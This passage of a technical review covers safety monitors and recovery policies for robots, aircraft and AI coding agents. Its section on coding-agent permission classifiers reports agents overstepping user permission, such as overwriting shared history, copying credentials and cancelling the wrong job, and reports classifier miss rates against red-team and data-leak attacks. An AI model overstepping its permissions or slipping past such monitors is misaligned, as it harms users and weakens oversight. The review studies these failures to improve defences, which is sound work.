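The 95.1% figure also doesn't measure whether the alarms came in time. The detector compares the highest score in the whole run with the threshold, so the figure would be the same if every alarm came after the cable had hit the floor. In one failed run that the researchers plotted, the score climbed quickly before the drop, while the robot was pulling at a cable that was already plugged in. But the score also rose during aborted attempts to grab a cable, which were not failures.

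Some detectors are accurate partly because they flag failures late. A successful run ends when the task is done, while a failed one often continues until time runs out. A score that accumulates over the run, as STAC's does, is therefore higher by the end of failed runs partly because they are longer. Römer and colleagues found that accumulating scores could raise accuracy but made detection much slower than a sliding window did.

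They propose a measure called *timestep-wise accuracy* to penalize late alarms. Ordinary balanced accuracy gives each caught failure a credit of 1, while the new measure gives 1 − *d*, where *d* is the time of the alarm as a fraction of the run's maximum length. A detector that classifies every run correctly, but only after 90% of that time has passed, has a balanced accuracy of 1 but a timestep-wise accuracy of (0.1 + 1)/2 = 0.55, hardly better than the 0.5 of a detector that never raises an alarm. FIPER scored 0.65, and its alarms came 30% of the way through on average.

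A safety filter needs a different number, because it matters less how long the run has lasted than whether the recovery can still work. We can define

warning time = last moment at which the recovery would succeed − moment of the alarm.

Suppose a run can last 60 seconds and the alarm comes 30% of the way through, at 18 seconds. If the recovery would have worked until 40 seconds, the alarm came with 22 seconds to spare. If it would have worked only until 10 seconds, the alarm came 8 seconds late and should count as a miss. In a simulator, engineers can find the last moment when recovery would work by saving the state at every step of a failed run and starting the recovery from each one. On a real robot, they can mark the moment of failure in the video and subtract the time the recovery needs.

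FIPER and Sentinel instead report the time from the start of the run to the alarm. In the box-closing task under ordinary conditions, STAC's alarms came after about 7 seconds and the vision-language model's after 21. These times show that STAC is faster, but not whether either method is fast enough. Agia acknowledges that Sentinel detects failures as they happen and is not designed to predict them.

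### Training on altered conditions

*Vision-language-action* policies are large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They often fail when the scene changes, and a detector trained on the old scenes may become unreliable at the same time. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether examples of altered conditions help.

They started from an existing method, SAFE, in which a small network called a *probe* reads the activations just before the policy's last layer. The probe learns from successful and failed runs to output a failure score at every step. It has to predict the run's outcome even from steps before anything has gone wrong, which encourages early warnings but may also lead it to give some harmless beginnings high failure scores.

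SAFECAST adds runs in which the researchers put distracting objects in the scene or reworded the instruction, then recorded whether the policy still succeeded. They used these runs both to train the probe and to set its threshold. They then tested it under other changes, such as new objects, different lighting and different starting positions. The table gives F1 scores, averaged over a range of thresholds, for two policies in simulation and two on a real robot arm. F1 combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught.

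| Policy | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulated | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulated | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in every case, but F1 is easy to misread when failures are common. If a share *p* of runs fail, a detector that raises an alarm on every run has an F1 of 2*p*/(1 + *p*). For the real π0, that score is 0.73, which means about 58% of its runs failed. SAFECAST's average F1 was well below 0.73, and it reached only 0.67 at the most sensitive threshold tested. An alarm on every run would be useless in practice, but a detector with a lower F1 than that is not yet reliable.

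When the researchers added runs with other lighting, other table surfaces and other kinds of rewording, the F1 score was generally lower than with distracting objects and simple paraphrases alone. This may be partly because they kept the amount of training fixed, so each example had less influence. A probe trained in simulation, with its threshold set on altered real runs, did slightly better on the real robot than one that used only real data (0.52 against 0.48). Real data was scarce, with 76 runs in the training set for π0, including the altered ones.

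### Approving the actions of language-model agents

Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands on a programmer's computer, where a harmful command can delete files or publish a password. These agents have traditionally asked the user before doing anything risky, but Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Both companies now offer a classifier that decides whether to allow a command instead of asking the user. It judges each command before it runs, so its warnings come in time as long as each harmful command is recognizable on its own.

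Both classifiers are general language models that use a written policy in place of labeled failures. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists actions to block, such as sending private data to untrusted destinations, searching for credentials, weakening security and causing irreversible damage.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system in which reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. Most other actions go to a fast yes-or-no filter, and a slower stage reasons about whatever the filter flags. The fast filter alone blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real actions by employees, while the full system blocked only 0.4%. But of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, the full system missed 17%, compared with 6.6% for the fast filter alone. With so few cases, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from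 9% to 30%. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

OpenAI's agent works inside a *sandbox*, which limits the files and network connections it can use, and a classifier reviews its requests to go outside it. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) illustrate the process with 10,000 actions, of which 720 needed review and 7 were refused. In their tests, the classifier approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved and refused 90.3% of artificial cases where the agent overstepped. But people approve almost everything, so the classifier may have been right to block some of the other 0.9%.

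Ji, Li and colleagues tested Anthropic's classifier independently in *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026) and got much worse results. They wrote 128 requests that left it unclear how far the agent's permission went, then judged each of the 253 resulting actions that changed something.

| Test | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
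| OpenAI, artificial harmful cases and real requests | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, ambiguous requests | 81% of 142 | 20% of 111 |

The percentages measure different things. Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, which makes their cases harder than ordinary work. Anthropic's 52 cases come from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

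The system's design explains part of the 81% miss rate. Of the 253 actions, 93 were file edits that never reached the classifier. These edits account for 51 of the 115 misses, and a better classifier could not have prevented those. But the classifier still missed 70% of the harmful actions that did reach it.

People are also bad at spotting dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user.

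### When the same command can be safe or harmful

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), and the agent overwrites the shared history. The classifier correctly identifies the overwriting but wrongly treats the request as permission. Blocking a command is simple, so these errors clearly show that locating the boundary can be harder than carrying out the response.

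Whether an action counts as a failure depends partly on permission. *SNARE* (2026) counts an agent as overeager if, without authorization, it changes files or reads one marked as sensitive. In one of its tests, an agent asked to prepare a data migration opened a credentials file and copied the live database's address into its script, although the user had not mentioned credentials. The benchmark varies whether the user gives permission, refuses it or doesn't mention it, so the same command can be acceptable in one version and a violation in another. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) contains 500 harmless tasks for measuring this behavior, but it tests the agents rather than the classifiers that guard them.

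Other missing facts concern the state of the computer. The command "git push" uploads code, which is routine if the repository is private and a leak if it is public. The command "git reset --hard" does harm only if there are uncommitted changes to the code, which it discards. When a user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the command doesn't show whether that job belongs to someone else. A classifier that receives only the text must give the same answer whether the command is harmless or harmful, just as a camera monitor must give the same answer for wet and dry roads that look alike.

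Unlike a camera, a computer can often look up the missing fact. Anthropic's system now checks whether the destination of an upload is public, private or trusted, and gives the classifier the code's status before any command that could discard work. Anthropic made these and other changes after the safety company Apollo Research attacked the system with artificial cases. The share of all Apollo's attacks that the system missed fell from 12% to 7%.

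More context doesn't always make a classifier more accurate. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations and tool outputs before the classifier evaluates an action, because explanations can be persuasive and outputs can contain hostile instructions. When the developers left both in, the classifier did worse on their test of overeager actions. But without the outputs, the classifier can't distinguish a job name the agent found in a list from one the agent made up.

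Another approach is to show the consequences of a command instead of guessing them from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents CAPER, which gives a separate approver evidence of what a command does before the change becomes permanent. It also describes YoloFS, which lets the agent work on a staging copy of the files and has a person review the accumulated changes. This works well for deleted or altered files. A payment is harder to test this way because the money leaves the account when the command runs.

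## Setting the alarm threshold

Almost every monitor described so far outputs a number, such as a risk, a safety value or a disagreement score. The filter compares that number with a threshold and starts the recovery when the number crosses it. Moving the threshold alone can make a useful filter miss most dangers or keep the agent from ever finishing.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 0.1% of an agent's steps are hazardous, and the monitor catches 95% of the hazards but raises an alarm on 2% of the safe steps. Over 100,000 steps, it catches 95 of the 100 hazards and raises 1,998 false alarms on the 99,900 safe steps, so only about 4.5% of its 2,093 alarms are real.

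If a share *p* of steps are hazardous, and the monitor catches a share *c* of those and flags a share *f* of the safe ones, then

share of alarms that are real = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When hazards are rare, *f* matters far more than *c*. Catching every hazard would raise the share to only 4.8%, while cutting false alarms from 2% of safe steps to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

Whether 4.5% is acceptable depends on how disruptive an interruption is. If the recovery always works, this monitor prevents one failure for every 21 needless interruptions, which is worthwhile if the failure is a crash and the interruption is a brief pause. But an agent that makes 15 decisions per second would have a false alarm on average about every three seconds, and might never finish its task.

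Test data can hide this problem, because researchers need plenty of hazards to test on. In the maze experiment by Mootz and colleagues, 16.8% of the recorded actions were hazards. Their best filter caught 98% of the hazards and rejected 16% of the safe actions, so just over half of its alarms were real. If one action in 1,000 were a hazard and the error rates stayed the same, only 0.6% of the alarms would be real.

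### How much a small change can do

In the block-lifting task, Nakamura and colleagues ran the SQRL safety critic from 50 starting positions at each of two risk limits. Lowering the limit from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of runs with a fallen red block from 28% to 22%, a difference of three runs, but raised the share of unfinished tasks from 4% to 70%.

The discount factor γ may explain part of this. A critic flags a failure that is certain to happen in *k* steps if γ^*k* is above the limit, so halving the limit makes the warning come ln 2/(−ln γ) steps earlier. That is less than 2 steps with γ = 0.65 but 69 with γ = 0.99.

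UNISafe, the filter that treats doubtful predictions as failures, has a threshold for how much its networks may disagree. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* reports what happened when the researchers moved this threshold by 0.3 either way in the simulated car test without recorded failures:

| Disagreement threshold | Unsafe states detected | Safe states accepted |
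|---|---|---|
| 0.3 lower | 96% | 85% |
| As calibrated | 95% | 93% |
| 0.3 higher | 43% | 98% |

Too strict a threshold reduced the share of safe states the filter correctly identified by eight percentage points, whereas too loose a threshold reduced the share of unsafe states it caught by 52 points. Because the recordings contained no failures, disagreement was the filter's only evidence of danger, so it had no other way to catch the unsafe states that a loose threshold missed.

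An exact safety value function has its boundary at zero, but Nakamura and colleagues explain that engineers often choose a positive threshold to allow for numerical errors and delays. They set their own alarm at 0.4 in the block-lifting simulation and 0.3 on the real arm.

### Calibrating on recorded hazards

Conformal calibration replaces a hand-picked threshold with one computed from examples. Suppose an engineer has *n* recorded hazards that played no part in training, and the monitor gives each a danger score, with higher scores meaning more danger. To miss at most a share δ of new hazards, the engineer sorts the scores from lowest to highest, computes

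*k* = δ(*n* + 1), rounded down,

and sets the threshold at the *k*-th lowest score. The monitor raises an alarm at that score or above.

This works because, if a new hazard comes from the same source as the *n* recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the combined sorted list (ignoring ties). The monitor misses it only if its score is below the threshold, meaning it takes one of the lowest *k* places. The chance of that is *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at most δ. With 99 recorded hazards and δ = 5%, *k* is 5, and the chance of a miss is 5/100.

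The rule requires *k* to be at least 1, so *n* must be at least 1/δ − 1. A 5% miss rate requires at least 19 recorded hazards, and a 0.1% miss rate requires at least 999. If a robot fails once in 50 runs, collecting 999 failures from ordinary operation takes about 50,000 runs. Engineers can cause failures on purpose to save time, but those failures may differ from the ones the robot encounters later.

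Mootz and colleagues applied the rule with δ = 2%. They took one hazard from each of 598 episodes, since hazards within an episode tend to resemble one another. Here δ(*n* + 1) is 11.98, so the threshold was the 11th lowest score. The filters' miss rates in new episodes were close to the 2% target.

Braking never takes the ball out of the recoverable set, so the ball can leave only through a missed hazard. The limit on misses therefore also limits how often a hazardous proposal takes the ball out of the set. A better or worse recovery would change which actions count as hazards, and the engineer would have to recalibrate the threshold.

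The guarantee holds for any score, however bad. If the score were a random number, the rule would still limit misses to 5%, by raising an alarm on about 95% of all steps. A poor score, or an encoder that drops the relevant information, therefore shows up as false alarms. So does a stricter limit on misses, as the same team found when they varied δ:

| Permitted miss rate | 0.2% | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
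|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe actions refused, separate safety encoder | 28% | 21% | 16% | 11% | 7% | 4% |
| Safe actions refused, frozen world model | 67% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 11% | 4% |

### How little data is enough, and for what

In *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) used this kind of calibration for systems that warn drivers when another car is about to come too close, and for a robot that grasps objects. They wanted a 5% miss rate from about 30 dangerous examples. That seems too few, because a warning system that misses 5% of dangers still has a 21% chance of catching all 30. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's miss rate is below 5% would take 59 dangers without a miss.

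Conformal calibration needs fewer examples because its guarantee is weaker. Its 5% miss rate is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new hazards, so the threshold from any one set can miss more than 5%. With 19 hazards, the threshold is the lowest score among them. The true miss rate exceeds 10% if none of the 19 comes from the lowest-scoring tenth of all hazards. The probability of this is 0.9¹⁹, or 14%. With 99 hazards and the threshold at the fifth lowest score, the probability of exceeding 10% falls to 2.5%. More examples therefore make the threshold more dependable even when the permitted miss rate stays the same.

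In many of their tests, Luo and colleagues kept misses below the limit while raising false alarms in less than 1% of safe situations. When they used worse scores, false alarms increased but misses did not.

*Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* saves data in another way. It uses every recorded hazard, meaning a state at which a person stopped the robot, for both training and calibration. The usual procedure sets some hazards aside for calibration, which is wasteful when there are only about 25. The method's score is the distance from the current state to the nearest hazard, and the alarm sounds when that distance is within a fixed radius. The paper proves that the hazards alone are enough to compute a radius with the promised miss rate.

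That guarantee is tied to the moment when the person stopped the run, so an alarm at that moment counts as a success even if it was too late for the recovery to help. The paper suggests marking a state several time steps earlier, which makes the alarm go off earlier. The maze filter doesn't have this problem, because it checks an action before the ball moves and its labels already record whether braking would still work.

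### Calibrating on normal runs

Most robots succeed far more often than they fail, so they provide more successful runs for calibration. Calibrating on these runs limits the false alarm rate but not the miss rate. The proof is the same, with normal runs in place of hazards.

Ward and colleagues calibrated their cable-dropping detector this way, using seven normal runs at a time and allowing a false-alarm rate of 15%. The limit can't be much stricter with only seven runs, because a new normal run has a one in eight chance of scoring higher than all of them. The share of normal runs that the detector passed had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across splits of the data.

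UNISafe's threshold also comes only from familiar data, because its designers had no examples of the unfamiliar situations it is supposed to detect. The calibrated threshold worked well in the experiment, but with a threshold 0.3 higher, the filter missed 57% of unsafe states. The guaranteed limit on false alarms would hold at both thresholds, since a higher threshold flags even fewer familiar predictions, so the guarantee can't be used to choose between them.

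### What the guarantee leaves out

A filter that misses 2% of all hazards can miss a much larger share of one kind, as did the filter that missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block. If engineers know the kinds in advance, they can calibrate a threshold for each and use the lowest. They then need at least 49 recordings of each kind for a 2% miss rate, and the lower threshold causes more false alarms.

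A monitor's miss rate applies to each hazard, not to each run. If an agent meets ten hazards in a run and the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each one, the chance of at least one miss is about 40%.

Misses may also cluster. Luo and colleagues point out that this hardly matters to an individual driver, who will rarely face more than one collision, but a company with a large fleet could have many warnings fail at once. In two real driving datasets, they found that misses were not strongly correlated.

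A more serious limit is the assumption that new hazards resemble the recorded ones. If an engineer calibrates the braking car's distance-based monitor on dry roads alone, its alarm at 20 m/s comes at least 25 m too late on a wet road, whatever the permitted miss rate and however many dry-road hazards the engineer records.

The agent's own behavior can break the assumption even when its surroundings don't change. Suppose 90% of the recorded hazards are pushes straight into a wall, which get high scores, and 10% are glancing contacts, which get low ones. A threshold that misses 5% of all hazards may miss half of the glancing contacts. If the task policy has learned never to drive straight into a wall, all its hazards are glancing contacts, and the monitor misses half of them. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, and they leave it to future work to extend the guarantee to actions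 that a planner proposes.

Switching on the filter also changes which states the agent visits, because after an intervention it continues from states that an unfiltered agent might never have reached. An engineer could record new hazards with the filter running, but a good filter leaves few to record. *Conformal Policy Control* addresses this shift by limiting how far a new policy may depart from one known to be safe, and it sets the limit by calibrating on data from the safe policy.

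### Adjusting the threshold during operation

If conditions change, a monitor can keep recalibrating. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start with a system that predicts a range for the next value in a sequence and then observes the value. An error is a value outside the range. After each step, their rule updates the error rate that it uses to set the next range:

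α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t).

Here α is the error rate the user wants, err_t is 1 after an error and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast the rule adjusts α_t. A lower α_t gives a wider range. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, each error lowers α_t by 0.04 and each correct prediction raises it by 0.01, so one error in every five steps produces no net change.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over *T* steps, α_t changes by λ(α*T* − number of errors). It can't drift far, because below 0 the range becomes infinitely wide and errors stop, and above 1 the range is empty and every step is an error. Therefore

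|share of errors − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + λ)/(λ*T*),

where α₁ is the starting value. This holds for any sequence of data, including one in which the road turns to ice. Starting from α₁ = 0.2 with the settings above, the right-hand side is 17/*T*, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

Gibbs and Candès tested the rule on daily stock-market volatility with a target error rate of 10%. A fixed version failed badly for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive one stayed near the target. The adaptive version also did well on the other 11 stocks they examined.

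The guarantee covers only the long-run average, which is a weakness for a safety monitor. A long stretch without errors raises α_t toward 1, where the range is narrowest. In the worst case, it then takes 25 errors in a row to bring α_t back to 0 and force a wide range. At 15 decisions per second, that takes 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 33 m. A smaller λ would slow the reaction further, and a larger one makes the range swing between too wide and too narrow. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) develops a version that limits the average error over shorter periods, but that limit doesn't cover the next decision.

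### An adaptive threshold for a learned filter

The update rule requires feedback after each step on whether the prediction was right. This feedback is often unavailable for a safety filter, because nobody observes whether a blocked action would have led to failure. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) therefore check the learned value function against itself. Their filter, ACoFi, records the value *Q* of the action it executes. When the next image arrives, it recomputes that value from the new state with the discounted reachability equation. The filter's overestimate is max{*Q* − *R*, 0}, where *R* is the recomputed value.

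The adaptive rule turns the history of these errors into a safety allowance *q*. ACoFi lets the task policy act only if the value of its proposed action is at least

*q* + γε + (1 − γ)ℓ,

where ℓ is the present margin and ε is the lowest value the user wants to permit. With γ = 0.98, ε = 0.1 and ℓ = 5, the threshold is 0.2 when the value function has been accurate and 2.2 when *q* has grown to 2. If there have been too many recent errors, *q* becomes infinite and the recovery takes over regardless of the proposed action.

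Huriot and colleagues trained a filter on a simulated car with constant speed, then disturbed its speed and steering at random. The car had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles, which took about 600 steps. The table gives the average number of steps per run in which the learned safety value was too low, and the number in which the recovery was in control:

| Conditions | Unsafe steps, no filter | Unsafe steps, fixed threshold | Unsafe steps, ACoFi | Recovery steps, fixed threshold | Recovery steps, ACoFi |
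|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 10 | 22 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 14 | 22 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 | 18 | 26 |
| Both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 18 | 26 |

With α set to 0.2, the guarantee would have allowed up to about one violation in five steps under the task policy. The actual rate was well below 1%, so the guarantee explains little of the good result. ACoFi's threshold is higher than the fixed one whenever the margin is above ε, even if *q* is zero. Part of the improvement may therefore come from extra caution, which a higher fixed threshold could also have provided.

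A harder driving task gives better evidence for adapting the threshold. Over 1,000 steps, the car had 140 unsafe steps with the fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi, or 20 with α = 0.1. The recovery policy was in control for a similar number of steps, 435 with the fixed threshold and 424 with ACoFi (463 with α = 0.1). Both filters used the same recovery policy, so ACoFi's advantage came from switching to it at better moments. Both filters also reduced the number of goals the car reached, from about six per run to about one.

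In both tests, Huriot and colleagues used the learned value function to determine which steps were unsafe, and they don't report collisions. If the value function is wrong in the same way before and after a step, the filter has no error to learn from. This is why ACoFi failed on Cao and Bansal's slippery floor, where its error score stayed at zero for several steps after the car sped up.

Cao and Bansal's filter, which applies the same update rule to prediction gaps, also has a weak guarantee. With the settings from their tomato experiment, the guarantee is that in at least 75% of similar runs, the observed latent state falls outside the filter's search region in at most a fraction 0.45 + 17/*T* of steps. The evidence for the filter is that it prevented failures in experiments.

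## Choosing a recovery and finding out whether it or the monitor fails

The right threshold for starting a recovery depends on which recovery the engineer has chosen. The simplest kind is a fixed maneuver, such as full braking. It needs no training and little information, and engineers can test it thoroughly, but it only works where one response suits nearly every danger.

Another kind of recovery returns the agent to a state it can hold, such as a pole balanced upright or an aircraft in level flight. A simple feedback rule can often do this by correcting in proportion to the distance from that state. Some learning agents go back to their starting position. Thananjeyan and colleagues consider a full reset impractical or inefficient in many cases, so their recovery policy only has to reach a nearby state that the critic rates as safe.

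A system can also plan its recovery with a model. In the object extraction task, Thananjeyan and colleagues' planner worked in five rounds. In each round it tried 400 sequences of 15 actions in a learned model, then used the 40 with the lowest predicted risk to generate the next 400. Planning can find an escape that nobody programmed, but it takes computing time and depends on the model being right. A network that has learned to recover responds faster, but engineers can trust it only in situations like those it trained on.

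The choice of recovery also affects how hard the monitor is to build. One formula predicts where full braking will stop a car, but to predict the result of a learned recovery, the monitor has to simulate it or learn from its past results.

### A fighter jet that pulls itself up

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then took over and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*).

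The system uses a fixed maneuver, rolling the aircraft upright and climbing at 5 G, according to Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article published by the US Air Force. To decide when to start the maneuver, it predicts the aircraft's path from its altitude and satellite-derived position, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It prompts the pilot first and takes control only if the pilot does nothing.

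A simplified calculation shows why the timing is harder than the maneuver. Suppose the jet keeps a steady speed *v* while it pulls 5 G out of a dive at an angle θ below the horizontal. Before it is level, it loses a height of

(*v*²/*g*) ln((5 − cos θ)/4),

where *g* is 9.8 m/s². At 200 m/s, this is about 134 m from a 30° dive and 481 m from a 60° dive. If rolling upright takes one second, the jet falls another 100 m in the shallow dive and 173 m in the steep one. The same maneuver therefore has to start about 235 m above the ground in one case and 655 m in the other. An alarm set for the shallow dive would come far too late in the steep one, and an alarm set for the steep dive would take the controls about four seconds too early in the shallow one.

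Shapiro lists the Air Force's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Early alarms matter because of this ranking. Pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets and stay in close formation, so a system that prevented every crash by intervening early would fail the second requirement. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) is about avoiding such unnecessary interventions.

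The first requirement is that the recovery itself must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or send it out of control. These limits also move the boundary. If the jet could pull only 4 G, it would lose 629 m of altitude instead of 481 m while leveling out from the 60° dive.

In tests that ended in 2010, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 flights without a failure. Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* says it had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft since entering service in 2014, most recently in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's undated product page, *Auto GCAS*, lists 12 saves. These counts leave out any crashes the system failed to prevent, but an Air Force Research Laboratory expert quoted by Wetsig says it has "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 versions that carry it.

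Engineers can therefore get the timing right when the maneuver is fixed and the terrain is mapped. But Shapiro writes that the system became fully functional only after years of testing and improvements in digital mapping, which is needed for the monitor but not for the climb.

The laboratory's next system, which also avoids other aircraft, is better evidence that locating the boundary is the harder part. Wetsig reports that the system's algorithms passed flight tests in 2017, but that the Air Force could not put it into service without a suitable data link for aircraft to exchange their positions and speeds. The aircraft could already perform the escape maneuver but lacked the information to decide when to start it.

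### Simulating the recovery before accepting an action

A monitor can simulate a recovery instead of learning where it works, an approach called *backup-policy shielding*. Before each action, the monitor predicts the state the action would lead to and simulates the recovery from there for a fixed number of steps. It accepts the action only if the simulated run avoids failure and ends in a *holding set*, a group of safe states that the recovery never leaves. For a braking car, the holding set is the states in which the car is stopped short of the obstacle.

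Suppose the car is 40 m from the obstacle, travelling at 20 m/s on a dry road, and the task policy proposes to keep going for another tenth of a second. That would leave the car 38 m from the obstacle, where it could still brake to a stop with 3 m to spare, so the filter accepts. At 36.5 m, the same proposal would leave the car 34.5 m away, too close to stop in time. The filter rejects the proposal and brakes immediately, and the car stops with 1.5 m to spare.

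If the predictions are exact, this one check at each step protects the agent indefinitely. Mootz and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose the agent is in a recoverable state *x*₀, meaning that the recovery would take it through states *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*_H without a failure, with *x*_H in the holding set.

- If the filter accepts the proposed action, the next state is recoverable, because that is what the filter checked.
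- If the filter rejects it, the recovery acts and the agent moves to *x*₁. From there, the recovery would pass through *x*₂, …, *x*_H and one further state, *x*_{H+1}. The states up to *x*_H contain no failure. Since *x*_H is in the holding set and the recovery never leaves that set, *x*_{H+1} is in it too. So *x*₁ is recoverable.

Either way, the next state is recoverable, and the same argument applies to every later step. No recoverable state is a failure, so an agent that starts in a recoverable state never fails. The proof holds for any task policy, even one that chooses its actions at random.

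It assumes that the simulation matches reality. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) relaxes this assumption by learning a model that gives a range of uncertainty for each prediction. Its filter accepts an action only if the whole range stays clear of failure and ends inside the holding set. If the chance of a wrong approval is at most 1 in 10,000 per step, the chance of any failure in 1,000 steps is at most 1,000 times that, or 10%.

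They calculate the range with formulas because random simulation would be too slow. Showing with 99% confidence that an action's risk is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000 simulated runs without a failure, repeated before every action. (The paper's figure of 46,000 is ten times too low for the formula it uses.) Some violations occurred early in training, while the model was still inaccurate, but by the end the filter kept the agent safe in all ten simulated tasks.

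The simulated recovery can also provide a number instead of a yes or no. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) use the lowest margin during the simulated recovery, or the margin by which it ends inside the holding set if that is lower. As this number falls toward zero, their filter mixes more of the recovery's command into the pilot's, so the takeover is gradual. They tested it on a modified F-16 in 14 scenarios over five flights. The aircraft stayed within its limits on acceleration, altitude and position, even when the pilot tried to break them.

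### How a weaker recovery shrinks the recoverable set

Hobbs and colleagues emphasize that the existence, size and shape of a safe set all depend on the controller. In the stopping formula, the distance a car needs grows as its deceleration gets smaller, so every state that is recoverable with weak brakes is also recoverable with strong ones, but not the other way around. At 20 m/s on a dry road, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop in time when it is between 35 and 110 m from the obstacle, but a car that brakes at 2 m/s² cannot.

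A simulation that is too short can also make the filter reject safe speeds. A car traveling at 20 m/s takes 0.5 seconds to react and another 2.5 seconds to brake to a stop. If the filter simulates only 2 seconds, the car is still moving at the end of every run, so the filter rejects that speed even on an empty road. The highest speed it accepts is 12 m/s, because at that speed the car reacts and stops in exactly 2 seconds. The brakes work as well as before, so the lower speed limit comes from the monitor.

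Adding another recovery never shrinks the recoverable set and may enlarge it. Suppose a branch blocks one lane and the car needs 25 m to swerve around it. If the branch is 30 m away and the other lane is free, the car can swerve but can't stop in time. If the branch is 40 m away and the other lane is occupied, the car has to brake, and it has enough room to stop. A filter that simulates both recoveries can accept any action after which at least one would succeed, provided the car then follows through with that one. If the filter could try every possible recovery, its recoverable set would include everything outside the unsafe set.

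A weak recovery can keep a robot from doing its task. Goodall and Belardinelli tested their filter on a simulated one-legged robot that had to hop forward. The recovery was a feedback rule for holding the robot near a balanced posture. The filter overrode the task policy at every step, so the robot earned 1,000 points for staying upright, one per step, and none for moving forward.

The recovery may be at fault, because the feedback rule perhaps couldn't have saved a hopping robot. It's also possible that the rule could have saved it, but the monitor fell short because the holding set the researchers verified was too small for the filter to confirm this. An outside observer couldn't tell which had happened. The researchers call for better recoveries that work over larger regions, and describe verifying large enough holding sets as an open problem.

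### What was running when the robots failed

Recovery RL provides a rare direct count. For each violation of a safety constraint, Thananjeyan and colleagues recorded whether the recovery policy was already in control. The table gives the share of violations for which it was, with two versions of the recovery:

| Task | Learned recovery | Recovery that plans |
|---|---|---|
| Object extraction | 95% | 98% |
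| Object extraction with a moving arm in the way | 55% | 27% |
| Maze, position known | 83% | 86% |
| Maze, camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Physical robot, camera images | 0% | not tested |

Late alarms count against the recovery, so the recovery may only appear to be at fault in object extraction. A useless monitor that always raised its alarm one step before a collision would push the recovery's share of failures to 100%. On the physical robot, the monitor appears to be at fault, and the researchers themselves call the critic the bottleneck in that task.

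The share doesn't measure how good a recovery is either. In object extraction, the planning-based recovery led to far fewer violations than the learned one, yet its share is slightly higher. Even if a better recovery prevents most of the failures that would otherwise happen while it is active, those that remain can still make up nearly all of a much smaller total.

The moving arm gives more useful evidence. With the recovery that plans, adding the arm cut the share of violations that came with an alarm from 98% to 27%. The monitor probably missed the others because the arm's position was hard to predict. A looser alarm setting doesn't explain the change, because the settings let the critic flag certain failures up to eight steps ahead with the arm and only six without it.

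The 0% on the physical robot comes from only three training runs. The critic there used small camera images, without readings of the instrument's position. Relying on images can't explain the result by itself, because the agent in the image maze also had only images, and its recovery was active in most violations. The maze critic had trained on more than three times as many recorded steps, which may have helped.

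Thananjeyan and colleagues find the high shares encouraging, because a system that detects danger but can't escape it could call a human supervisor. That works only if the supervisor has enough time to respond after the alarm, and six steps may not be enough.

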